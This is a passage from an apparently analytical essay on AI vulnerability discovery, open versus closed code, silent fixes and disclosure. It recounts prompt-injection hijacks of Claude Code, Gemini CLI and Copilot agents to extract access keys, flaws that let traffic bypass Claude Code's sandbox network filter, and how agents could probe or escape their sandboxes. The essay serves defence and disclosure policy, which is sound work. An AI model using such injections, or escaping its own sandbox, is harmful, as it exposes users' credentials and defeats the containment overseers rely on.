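Source code helped every model, and overall it made success about 1.6 times as likely. If that ratio approximates L, it is well below the 3 to 5 that Anderson cites for mature systems. Under the simplest version of the earlier test, publication would then be a net benefit if outsiders did more than about 36 minutes of work for every hour the owner does. At L = 5, they would have to do more than four hours.

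This is a rough estimate from short attempts at one kind of flaw, and an agent can learn a lot about business logic just by using the program. The estimate also leaves out the outsiders who test closed programs anyway and any extra attackers that publication attracts. The ratio for GPT-5.4 alone is 2.2.

Yang and colleagues had disguised the programs so that models wouldn't recognise them. When they restored the names and other identifying details for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21 to 41 per cent, a larger increase than access to source code gave across the full set. A model's prior knowledge of a program may therefore help an attacker as much as the code does, and a company can't remove that knowledge by closing its repository. Schneier and Lie similarly expected models to do best on popular open-source software and worst on unusual systems such as medical devices, although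 an attacker who knows the field could compensate for the model's weakness. Claude Code is closed, but it is probably too widely discussed for unfamiliarity to protect it much.

Attackers can learn more about an agent that runs on users' own computers, because they can take the compiled program apart. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested how well AI agents find flaws in compiled programs, using 20 components of Windows services that contained 64 vulnerable functions. Without special tools, Codex found 61 of them and Claude Code found 49, but neither could produce a working test that proved a flaw was real. A specialised agent called SLYP found all 64 and produced such a test in 67.5 per cent of cases. Codex and Claude Code became competitive at this step once they had SLYP's tools.

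In a larger experiment, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 parts of the Windows kernel with no hint of where to look. Using seven models, at a total cost of $53,500 in model use, the agents found 146 previously unknown flaws that could still crash a version of Windows released nine months later, or about one for every $370. A crash was enough to count, so attackers may be unable to do more than crash Windows with some of these flaws. But the agents found flaws in all 12 parts, including a licensing driver that even sandboxed programs can reach. A serious flaw in that driver could let code escape its sandbox.

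Kim and colleagues didn't have the Windows source to compare against, but they tested one model, GPT-6 Sol, without other aids. Without symbols, the function names that Microsoft offers for download, it found 37 per cent fewer flaws. Without a disassembler, which makes machine code more readable, it found 67 per cent fewer. A developer can withhold symbols but can't stop outside attackers from using a disassembler. An agent may find it harder to study its own sandbox if the sandbox contains no disassembler and blocks downloads.

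Better tools can sometimes make up for missing source code entirely. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, read the source of a flawed function and dismissed the flaw because it lost track of a multiplication. Veritas found the flaw in a compiled copy with all the names removed. It first traces how an attacker's data moves through the program, then gives the model the relevant calculations to reason about. The researchers presumably chose this example because it favours their system, though Veritas also found 90 per cent of the flaws in their benchmark, all of them out-of-bounds errors. Less capable tools still struggle without the source. According to *VulDec* (2026), detectors that examine code without running it tend to get worse or fail when they have only a reconstruction of the source.

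Models can also identify a flaw by comparing the compiled program before and after a fix. However, the agents in *CyberBinGym* (2026) did this far more often than they built a working attack.

### Cal.com closes its code

On 14 April 2026 Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, took its main code private after five years as an open-source project. Its co-founder Pumfleet argued in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that finding flaws used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, whereas an AI can now scan a public codebase systematically. Pumfleet wrote that publishing code had become "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com released a separate version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under an open licence, and says its production code has since changed a great deal, including the parts that handle logins and data.

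Cal.com faced a real danger. In January, according to WhyOps, the company Gecko Security had used AI to find flaws in Cal.com's service that let an attacker take over accounts. Strix, a company that makes AI agents for security testing, had also been reporting flaws to Cal.com in the weeks before the closure, and it praised Cal.com's response (Strix, 2026).

Pumfleet also complained that each AI scanner finds different flaws, so a company never knows when it has found enough. This resembles Anderson's example of a million equally obscure flaws, where extra searching barely helps defenders. There is some evidence that scanners find different flaws. In 77 of 110 cases where one model found a new flaw in the Windows kernel, another model had examined the same function and never reported a flaw there. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best model found 35 of the 132 flaws when given the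 source code, while all six models together found 58.

But searches also overlap, and Anthropic had to discard many of its reports because its own models had found the same flaw more than once. Related models probably also miss the same flaws, so a defender would do better to use several different models than to trust one scan that finds nothing.

Discourse replied that it would stay open. It argued that AI can attack a web application without its source, because much of the program runs in the user's browser, and that closing the rest mainly reduces the number of defenders who can examine it. Discourse had scanned its own code with GPT-5.4 for several days, and its latest monthly release fixed 50 security issues found that way. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at list prices, or about $50 under a subscription. Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside testing the year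 before.

The 50 fixes show that a defender can search before attackers do, but they aren't evidence that openness helped. Discourse's own team ran the scans, and Cal.com could run the same ones on private code. The case for openness depends on outsiders who search the code and report what they find, and Discourse doesn't say how many of its recent fixes came from them. Discourse suspected that companies close their code for business reasons, such as fear that competitors will copy it, and then call the decision a security measure. That may be true, but a company's motive isn't evidence of whether its code becomes safer.

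Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) puts more weight on sharing the work. It divides the response to a flaw into finding it, checking it, coordinating with others and spreading the fix. An open community can share all four jobs, while a closed vendor has to do them alone. This advantage grows if results keep improving as spending rises, as Willison (2026) reports from a UK government evaluation of Mythos. GPT-6 Sol showed the same pattern on the Windows kernel, finding 22 flaws in the second third of its budget and 43 in the last third.

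Suppose ten companies each spend $10,000 a year searching for flaws in the engine that runs their agents' code. If they all use the same open engine, it gets $100,000 of searching, while separate closed engines would get $10,000 each. Outsiders already pay for some searches of open code. Anthropic searches open projects without requiring their maintainers to buy a scan, and GitHub has published an AI search framework that has led to more than 80 reported flaws. A single agent's permission check benefits less from these searches, just as it benefits less from human readers.

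Metabase (2026), another company with an open-source product, was more sympathetic to Cal.com. It thought open projects used to benefit from the attention of skilled researchers, but that this advantage largely disappears when anyone can run an automated search. It expected open and closed programs to end up in a similar state, with the transition being harder for open ones. If that is right, closing the code may help for a few months or years, even if it makes little difference in the long run.

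Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* is about AI and security in general, not Cal.com's choice. It predicts that defenders will have the advantage in new software, because developers can use AI to find and fix flaws as they write it. Schneier is less confident about existing commercial and open-source programs, where old code stays in use and fixes take time to reach users.

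### The claim that open code is 5 to 10 times easier to exploit

To support its decision, Cal.com quoted an estimate by Huzaifa Ahmad, who runs the testing company Hex Security, that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit" than closed ones. The quote appears in a ZDNet report excerpted on Slashdot. Hex Security doesn't appear to have published a method for the estimate.

Cal.com published a much smaller number on its blog the day before the closure. A guest post by Ahmad, *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, reported that access to source code increased detection by about 20 per cent on XBow, a public set of test applications. The post also describes about 2,000 flaws that Hex's agents found at 28 companies, but it doesn't compare companies with open code to those without. Ahmad also warned that closed source "doesn't make you safe by default".

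The two figures could be compatible, since an attack can require exploiting several flaws in a row. If source code made each of four steps 1.6 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about 6.6 times as likely to succeed, but nothing in Ahmad's post suggests that the estimate came from a calculation like this. Hex sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about their exposure. The controlled results of Yang and colleagues are a better guide, and they are much closer to 20 per cent than to tenfold.

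### Fixing what the searches find

The case for closed code assumes that the vendor uses its access to find and fix flaws before anyone else does. Microsoft was well placed to do this, because it had money, the source code and early access to Mythos. ProPublica obtained a recording and slides from an internal meeting in mid-May 2026, which showed that Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. The team expected to reach the important ones in August and then start on about 300 moderate ones. The company had also found hundreds of critical or important flaws in products such as Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot, and had not yet patched most of them.

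The engineers treated 31 May as the date when others would have models that could find the same flaws. One took comfort in thinking that attackers wouldn't have the source code, but colleagues replied that some of it had leaked over the years. Microsoft told ProPublica that it designs its security on the assumption that determined attackers may get its code, which is Kerckhoffs's principle. It released fixes for more than 600 flaws on 14 July, a record at the time, so it was clearly working through the backlog. Even so, a well-resourced vendor with private code needed months to fix what one model had found in weeks. A smaller company that closes its code but doesn't search it for flaws would leave the same kinds in place without knowing.

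Secrecy has some value while reported flaws remain unpatched. Anyone can repeat a search of an open project, and in November maintainers had yet to patch about 4,450 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. An attacker who ran a similar search would probably find some of the same ones. With a closed product, the attacker would have to work from the compiled program or the running service. If L is only about 1.6, that would take somewhat more work but wouldn't delay a determined attacker by months.

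The case for open code assumes that maintainers can keep up with reports, and the ledger gives reason to doubt that too. The 5,087 reports average more than seven per project, and many projects depend on volunteers. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, or 71 per cent, far more than they had patched. Anthropic has described the human capacity to sort, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck, and it considers maintainers' workload when it contacts them. Delay is risky because finders usually keep a new flaw private for only about 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Discourse has suspended cash rewards for reports because AI has made flaws so easy to find that Discourse can no longer judge fairly who should be paid.

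AI can also write fixes, but less reliably than simple tests suggest. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks from 32 real projects. The top three stopped the original crash in more than 97 per cent of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75 and 82 per cent when the tests included other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and to about half when the tests also checked that the program still did its normal work correctly.

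Agents often added a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying mistake elsewhere in the code. One agent's patch stopped a crash in the programming language mruby, but the program could still silently give wrong answers, and other operations remained vulnerable. The human-made fixes to OpenClaw's command check had a similar weakness. A maintainer who accepted AI patches after testing only the reported attack would clear the backlog quickly but leave many of the flaws in the code, where later searches could find them.

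## Disclosure, silent fixes and the race to exploit them

Announcing a fix alerts attackers as well as users, so fixing a flaw silently helps only if it delays attackers more than it delays users. Suppose a third of the remaining users update each week after an advisory, but only a tenth do after a silent fix, and that attackers need a week to build an attack from the advisory. When the attacks begin, 67 per cent of users still run the flawed version. After a silent fix, that share takes almost four weeks to fall as low, so fewer users are exposed at the start of the attacks only if attackers need longer than that to spot the fix and exploit the flaw. The delay would have to be longer still to make up for uninformed users continuing to update slowly after the attacks begin. If every copy updated itself overnight, though, a silent fix would leave few users exposed.

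### Fixes that attackers can read early

An open project that works in public can't hide a fix until release as a closed one can, and the fix is often visible long before the flaw is announced. According to *Silent Taint-Style Vulnerability Fixes Identification* (2024), open projects' fixes appear in public repositories weeks before the announcement. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites an estimate that a Linux kernel fix is in the main version for 100 days on average before the flaw gets a CVE. Sometimes attackers can learn of a flaw without seeing the fix. Liu, Zhou and colleagues write in *An empirical study on vulnerability disclosure management of open source software systems* that people report and discuss many flaws on public platforms before anyone formally discloses them.

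Most Linux users don't run the main version of the kernel, so a fix made there has to pass to several maintained branches and then to the kernels that distributors such as Ubuntu supply. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), this often takes dozens of days, and occasionally more than half a year when someone overlooks a fix. An attacker can study the fix throughout that time.

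### What disclosure does to the speed of fixes

Early disclosure also puts pressure on developers. *The Sound of Silence* cites an estimate that immediate disclosure makes vendors release a fix 35 days sooner, and the model by Arora and colleagues also predicts faster fixes. But if a vendor would have taken 80 days in private and takes 45 in public, users spend those 45 days exposed to anyone who read the announcement. The paper also cites a study of six projects in which fixes came 52 days after disclosure on average, although developers fixed almost half of the flaws within a week.

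These figures don't separate open developers from closed ones. Veracode found that open projects fixed bugs faster, which favours openness, but Schryen found that the vendor's policy mattered more.

Vendors usually fix flaws before they are disclosed. *The Sound of Silence* cites a large analysis which found that, since 2008, vendors had fixed 80 per cent of flaws before disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined a random sample of 312 from 735 Java flaws and also found that most vendors release a fix before they announce the flaw.

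*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examines Maven, the main registry for Java packages, in more detail. It calls a fix silent if the flaw stayed private until it appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database, so the term includes ordinary coordinated disclosure. A fix is transparent if somebody described the flaw publicly, usually before it appeared in the database. Some of the counts below are calculated from the percentages the paper reports.

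| | Silent fixes | Transparent fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 332 | 261 |
| Fixed release available before disclosure | 271 (81.6%) | 216 (82.8%) |
| No fixed release yet at disclosure | 61 (18.4%) | 45 (17.2%) |

Projects that kept a flaw private were no more likely to have a fixed release ready. This weakens the argument that developers need secrecy to prepare a fix. But the finding isn't evidence about attacks, and projects may choose secrecy for flaws that are harder to fix.

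For 106 flaws, the public notice came before the fixed release. In 66 of those cases, the fix was already in the repository, so attackers could read both the notice and the fix while users had no release to install. A closed vendor that announced a flaw too early would not have shown attackers the fix.

Advisories also take time to reach users who rely on automatic alerts, because GitHub reviews them before its alert service, Dependabot, warns the affected projects. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this review takes for advisories that maintainers publish in their own repositories. The median wait rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 5.7 days in May and 41.4 days in September. An attacker can read the maintainer's advisory on the first day, perhaps six weeks before users who wait for the alert hear about it.

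The likely cause is the volume of advisories. GitHub's database gained 10,492 reviewed advisories between January and 23 September 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. OpenClaw accounts for 629 of all the advisories in the database.

Segal and colleagues also looked for signs that AI had helped with the fixes, and found 469 advisories that cite changes with traces of a coding agent. In 448 of them, a developer had credited the agent directly. Such advisories made up between 6.4 and 9.9 per cent of the monthly total from July to September. Many developers probably use an agent without recording it, so the real share is likely higher. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review these advisories and 19 days to review others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. The study measured only the wait for review, so AI may still have helped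 developers write the fixes faster.

### How soon attacks follow

Security companies publish several measures of how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated minus seven days, so on average exploitation began a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier figures from Google's threat intelligence group. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, reports a median from 3,549 CVE-exploit pairs from ten sources. Rapid7 (2026) instead counts the newly disclosed flaws of severity 7 or higher that attackers went on to exploit.

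| Source | Measure | Earlier figures | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Mean days from patch to exploitation | 63 in 2018, −1 in 2024 | −7 |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Median days from disclosure to exploit | 771 in 2018, 68 in 2021, 5.3 in 2023 | 0 |
| Rapid7 | Serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation | 71 the year before | 146 |

A negative mean doesn't imply that attackers usually strike before the patch. If they exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean is minus seven, yet users of the second program had 16 days to update. Mandiant (2026) draws on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The attackers in those cases probably had more skill, and more access to unknown flaws, than the ones most people face.

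The median may have fallen from 771 days to zero partly because recent flaws have had less time to be exploited. If the pairs are grouped by year of disclosure, those from 2025 can include only quick exploits, whereas those from 2018 can include exploits that came years later. Both measures also leave out flaws that nobody exploited, so they can show how quickly attackers act when they do attack, but not how likely a given flaw is to be attacked.

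The share of exploits that existed on or before the day of disclosure is more useful for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or stay silent. Mayoral-Vilches reports that this share rose from 19 to 54 per cent over the same period. Some attackers already had exploits for the flaws in that group, so withholding the advisory would mainly have kept users from learning about them. For the other 46 per cent, the advisory or the fix may have helped attackers, and users would have benefited from a head start.

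None of these samples is specific to agents. The US catalogue of exploited flaws contains none of Claude Code's CVEs, so there isn't enough data to calculate a time to exploit for its containment code. The figures describe how fast attackers could move if they regularly targeted agents.

### Building an attack from a fix

Pu and colleagues tested how well an AI agent could trigger software flaws using only their published fixes as a guide. They used 100 Linux kernel flaws that researchers had already exploited for a Google programme that pays for demonstrated attacks. The agent received the fix, a virtual machine running the kernel as it was just before the fix, and tools for reading and debugging code. It was not allowed to search the internet for existing attacks. To succeed, it had to write a program that crashed the kernel by triggering the flaw.

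With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent succeeded on 56 of the 100 flaws at the first attempt. It averaged 19 minutes and $4 per flaw, including the failures, or about $7 per success. Repeated runs raised the total to 64. The researchers checked the first 56 by hand to make sure each crash came from the right flaw and the agent hadn't cheated.

A crash is only the first stage of an attack. To escape a sandbox through the kernel, an attacker would have to turn the crash into control of the machine, which the experiment didn't test. But the model dates from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Defenders can use the same method to find out which of their versions are vulnerable and which fixes to install first.

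In a 2024 experiment that Mayoral-Vilches recounts, an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, but only 7 per cent without them. At that time, withholding the description might have stopped most AI attacks. The kernel results suggest that withholding it now offers less protection if the fix itself is public, although the two experiments used different flaws and different definitions of success. Descriptions alone didn't make every flaw easy. The best systems in Mayoral-Vilches's survey solved about 13 per cent of CVE-Bench and 20 per cent of CyberGym, two harder sets of real flaws.

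Pu and colleagues told their agent which change was the security fix. When a developer fixes a flaw silently, an attacker first has to find the fix among the project's ordinary changes, and the difficulty of that search has been the main protection an open project gets from silent fixes. AI makes the search much cheaper. Suppose a project adds 200 changes in a week and one of them is a silent fix. The failed attempts in the kernel experiment cost about $6 each, so an attacker could test all 200 changes for about $1,200. Quickly filtering out changes to documentation and menus first would lower the cost.

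Incomplete fixes make the situation worse, because they draw attention to a flaw that is still partly there. The CyberGym tests turned up 18 old patches that were incomplete, as well as 34 previously unknown flaws. Anyone who studied one of those 18 patches closely could have attacked even users who had updated. This problem may grow, because AI-written patches often stop only the reported attack.

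### The hole in Claude Code's network sandbox

Claude Code is closed, but its sandbox runtime is an open library. In March 2026 Anthropic fixed a flaw in the library's public code without telling Claude Code's users, so attackers could read the fix while most users did not know they needed it.

When Claude Code's sandbox was released on 20 October 2025, it had two flaws that let traffic bypass the filter for approved sites. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes both.

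The first flaw affected people who had configured the sandbox to allow no sites. The library treated an empty list of allowed sites as permission to connect anywhere. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November, after 37 days. The flaw received a CVE on 4 December with a severity of only 1.8 out of 10, according to *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

That CVE names the library, not Claude Code. The researcher Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library. Guan objected that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library. A company that searched the CVE records for "Claude Code" would not have learned that the tool's sandbox had been open for five weeks.

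The second flaw was that the filter and the operating system read a site's name differently. The filter could approve a connection because the name appeared to belong to an approved site, and the operating system would then connect to a different site. The flaw affected people who had used a wildcard to approve a whole family of addresses. An attacker who combined it with prompt injection could have extracted passwords, access tokens and source code.

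| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic adds the fix to the public library |
| 30 March | Claude Code 2.1.88 appears on npm |
| 31 March | Version 2.1.89 appears |
| 1 April | Version 2.1.90 appears |
| 3 April | Guan reports the flaw through HackerOne |
| 20 May | Guan publishes an account of it |

Anthropic says its security team found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it, so the company closed the report as a duplicate. A spokesperson told Lyons that "anyone can view" the fix in the library's repository. Guan accepts this timeline but complains that Anthropic published no advisory, CVE or release note. Guan thinks a faulty sandbox is worse than none, because people without one at least know they are unprotected.

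Anthropic says the fix first appeared in version 2.1.88, while Guan says it was 2.1.90. Version 2.1.88 was also the release that exposed Claude Code's source, and Anthropic promptly removed it from npm, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The npm records in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) confirm that 2.1.88 came out three days after the public fix and was no longer available by 5 April. It was most likely the first fixed version, because Anthropic knows best what it put in each release. Someone checking an old installation should look for 2.1.90 or later, because 2.1.90 is the first version that stayed available and that both sides consider fixed. Version 2.1.89 probably had the fix too, but neither side mentions it.

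Anthropic's release notes support Guan's complaint. They have no entry for 2.1.88, perhaps because the company withdrew that version, and the notes for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 do not mention the network filter. But Anthropic evidently doesn't keep all sandbox repairs secret, since the notes for 2.1.92, three days later, describe a repair to another part of the sandbox.

Anthropic's practice with CVEs is also hard to explain by a single rule. Claude Code received its own CVEs in February and April 2026 for the settings-file and symbolic-link flaws in its sandbox. According to GitLab, both flaws came from the product's own behaviour, so the CVEs fit the principle that a CVE should name the component at fault. By that principle, the second network flaw should have received a CVE in the library's name, as the first did. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*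 records the advisory for the first flaw, but there seems to be none for the second.

The public fix was a poor substitute for a warning, because ordinary users of Claude Code had no good reason to watch the library's repository, while people looking for flaws in agents did. On 5 April, nine days after the fix became readable, the "stable" version on npm was still 2.1.85, which predates it. Users waited another six weeks for a public explanation, which came from Guan. The next day ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, told people to update immediately.

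There is no report that anyone exploited the flaw, and people whose copies updated automatically soon had the fix. But however quickly they got it, they couldn't learn from a silent fix that their sandbox had been unreliable for more than five months. With an advisory, they could have checked their records for unexpected connections and replaced any passwords that might have leaked. Guan recommends that anyone who used a wildcard on a machine that held credentials treat the whole period as a possible leak.

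### Bounties without advisories

In April 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported a similar pattern at several companies. Guan had used prompt injection to hijack three agents that work on GitHub projects and obtain access keys from each. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action, and Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

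Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid $100 in November. It rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub first replied that the problem was already known and that it could not reproduce it, then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or a CVE, so scanning tools had no entry to match against, and people who had pinned an old version might never learn that they were at risk.

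One reasonable argument against giving every prompt injection a CVE is that a model's tendency to follow planted instructions is not a mistake in one line of code, and no version fully corrects it. The argument is weaker when a developer changes the software around the model, for example to keep access keys out of its reach, because that change has a version number. Guan told Lyons that it can be reasonable either to issue a CVE or not to, but that users must always get an advisory.

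A missing CVE can slow repairs as well as warnings. *The Sound of Silence* notes that some companies let staff skip the usual approvals when contributing an urgent fix to an open project, but count a flaw as urgent only if it has a CVE.

Companies with open products were not clearly more forthcoming with warnings in these cases. Google's tool is built around Gemini CLI, whose source is public, yet Google handled the report much as the others did.

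By August there were some signs of change. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company Novee presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference that an attacker could exploit through a single GitHub issue. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which projects Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though this broke some existing set-ups. OpenAI separated the stages of its own automated workflow and documented that agents should not trust a particular instruction file.

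Anthropic's CVE is a clear improvement on its handling of Guan's report. OpenAI's response mainly helps people who read the documentation, and Novee's researchers warned that organisations with similar workflows could still be vulnerable. Three responses to one widely publicised talk are weak evidence of how these companies treat flaws that attract less attention.

### What European law requires

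The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act limits how much companies can keep secret. It covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, which probably include coding agents that customers install on their computers. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in two stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They report in steps, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so manufacturers generally don't have to report a newly discovered flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

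Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to repair flaws without delay, distribute security updates, run a process for coordinated disclosure, and disclose the flaws they have fixed.

The current duty would not have changed the Claude Code sandbox case, because there was no known attack. If the Act covers Claude Code, the same silent fix in 2028 would probably conflict with its requirement to disclose fixed flaws.

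Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the security company Alias Robotics, argues that AI undermines the reporting duty. If automated attacks run constantly and leave fewer traces, companies will find it harder to identify the separate, provable attacks that the law expects them to report. Alias Robotics would benefit from demand for the defensive AI tools it develops, but the argument is plausible for agents because prompt injections are hard to detect.

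The Act also places its duties on manufacturers, and legal critics cited by Mayoral-Vilches argue that this model suits open-source software poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI have staff who can meet a 24-hour deadline, but a library maintained by a few volunteers may have nobody on duty when a report arrives, even if several commercial agents depend on it.

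## How long products keep shipping old isolation engines

After a developer fixes a flaw in an isolation engine, users have to wait for sandbox makers to adopt the new version. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured this delay in their comparison of five sandbox products. All five engines are open source, and outsiders can usually look up which engine version a new installation will get.

Both authors work in industry. Their data cover five products on 20 and 21 May 2026, which is enough to show that long delays happen but not how common they are.

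### What the study measured

The study assumes that one operator runs untrusted code, such as a Python program written by an agent, on its own machines. It leaves out attacks between customers who share a server, leaks through processor timing, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. The results therefore apply better to people who host their own sandboxes than to users of a shared cloud service.

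Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed each product on the same Linux server with its default settings. They tested how much of the host's kernel could be reached from inside the sandbox, what sandboxed code could learn about the host, and which extra Linux protections an operator could add. They then used public records to find each engine's CVEs, the dates of its fixes, and any automated testing its developers do in public.

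The products ranked differently on almost every measure. Of 14 kernel features that past attacks have used, code could reach 5 under gVisor, 7 under E2B, 11 under Daytona and microsandbox, and 12 under arrakis. Yet gVisor revealed two details about the host that E2B and microsandbox hid, and Daytona revealed ten, including disk serial numbers.

Daytona also starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several protections, and operators have no setting to change this. Because the source is public, the researchers could trace the problem to one line of code. An operator could patch their own copy, though other parts of the program rely on those privileges.

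The researchers chose not to combine the results into an overall ranking, because operators have different priorities and a total score would hide the choice between them. Someone worried mainly about escapes would choose gVisor, the only product that met the study's standard for escape resistance without reservations. Someone who mainly wanted prompt fixes could accept Daytona, which failed that standard, and would reject arrakis and E2B. The researchers also expect that further live tests and a review of each product's configuration could overturn any ranking made now.

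### Published flaws and unexamined code

The next table covers CVEs published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026. Its last column is about fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes.

| Engine | Product that uses it | CVEs | CVEs that could let code reach the host | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Daytona | 4 | 4 | Two narrow tests |
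| gVisor | gVisor itself | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results |
| Firecracker | E2B | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | arrakis | 2 | 1 | 18 tests written, but not run routinely |
| libkrun | microsandbox | 0 | 0 | None |

The container runtime runc has the worst record, and three of its four flaws repeat a type of mistake that developers had fixed in earlier versions. Firecracker permits the fewest kinds of request to the host kernel, but it also had two flaws that could affect the host. Restricting these requests limits which code an attacker can reach but doesn't fix the mistakes in that code.

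The counts also omit the Linux kernel, which received about 3,500 CVEs in the same period. Because runc containers share the host's kernel, many of those flaws matter to Daytona's users.

libkrun's record of zero CVEs does not show that it is safe. The engine may have no serious flaws, nobody may have looked hard enough to find them, or its developers may have fixed some without requesting a CVE. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the most likely explanation is that nobody has looked hard enough. They found no published academic study of libkrun's security and no fuzzing in its repository. A search for "fuzz" returned five results, all parts of variable names for a graphical interface.

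Even with equal scrutiny, zero CVEs would be weak evidence, because libkrun is a small program, with about 72,000 lines of code to Firecracker's 85,000. At Firecracker's rate of CVEs per line, libkrun would be expected to have about 1.7 in two years, with about an 18 per cent chance of having none. At runc's lower rate, the expected number would be 0.9, and the chance of none about 39 per cent. Libkrun has also probably had less scrutiny than Firecracker, since it has about 2,100 GitHub stars to Firecracker's 34,200.

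A clean record can end quickly. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, like libkrun, had no CVEs in the first 20 months of the period, but they had four between them from January to May 2026. Their code is unlikely to have suddenly become worse in January, so a change in who was looking for vulnerabilities, or with what tools, is at least as plausible an explanation.

People also tend to assume that someone is testing a well-known open program. When the researchers checked Firecracker for public fuzzing, they found only a build option for people who want to bring their own fuzzer. They had believed that public fuzzing existed and had found about 60 per cent of Firecracker's flaws. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which develops Firecracker, may well fuzz it privately, but outsiders can't check that by reading the repository.

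Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing tests, including one for the part of the engine that handles virtual disks. That part contained CVE-2026-45782, a flaw that let a program use memory after releasing it and could lead to an escape. The project's automatic checks confirmed that the tests compiled but never ran them, though running the disk test might not have caught the flaw. A reviewer from Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, found it by hand.

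In Anderson's model, publishing an engine's code doesn't by itself add testing time. Anyone can read the code of both gVisor and libkrun, but gVisor is fuzzed continuously, while libkrun has no publicly visible fuzzing.

### From the engine's fix to the product

The study recorded 24 CVEs over the lifetimes of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor. For 23 of them, the developers released a fix on the day of the notice. The remaining fix, for a runc flaw that had returned after an earlier repair, took 26 days.

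This record shows that the three projects coordinate their announcements well, but not how fast they write fixes, because the count starts at the public notice rather than the private report. A project that took six months to repair a flaw and then announced the flaw and the fix together would also score zero days.

gVisor's developers release fixes first and announce the flaws much later. For its four CVEs since 2023, the fixed version came out 165, 370, 445 and 458 days before the notice. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider this better for operators than coordinated disclosure, because they have the fix before the flaw becomes public. That is true for operators who always install the latest release. Someone who had pinned an older version could have gone 15 months without a warning while the fix sat in a public repository. One of these fixes was also incomplete. It replaced a weak source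 of random numbers in October 2023, but in April 2026 the developers had to make the same change in five more places.

The products built on these engines varied much more. Daytona's documented installation uses Docker's own packages, which included a version of runc with all the fixes. In an earlier draft, the researchers reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed Daytona used Ubuntu's runc package. Ubuntu had declined to fix three escape flaws in that package, calling the changes too intrusive. So two people could run the same version of Daytona, and one could still be exposed to those three flaws because they installed Docker from Ubuntu.

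The microsandbox developers update libkrun every one to three months. No libkrun flaws have been published, however, so it is not possible to measure how long the developers take to ship a fix.

At the other extreme, arrakis had stayed on version 44.0 of Cloud Hypervisor since 4 February 2025. Its installation script specifies that version, and nothing updates it automatically. By 21 May 2026, 471 days later, Cloud Hypervisor's developers had published 12 newer releases.

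Those 471 days are the age of the pin, not patch lag. A product can keep an old engine for a year without missing a security fix if no fix was released in that time.

| Product | Reported age of pin | Missing fix | Patch lag by 21 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | 471 days | CVE-2026-27211, which could leak the host's data | 90 days |
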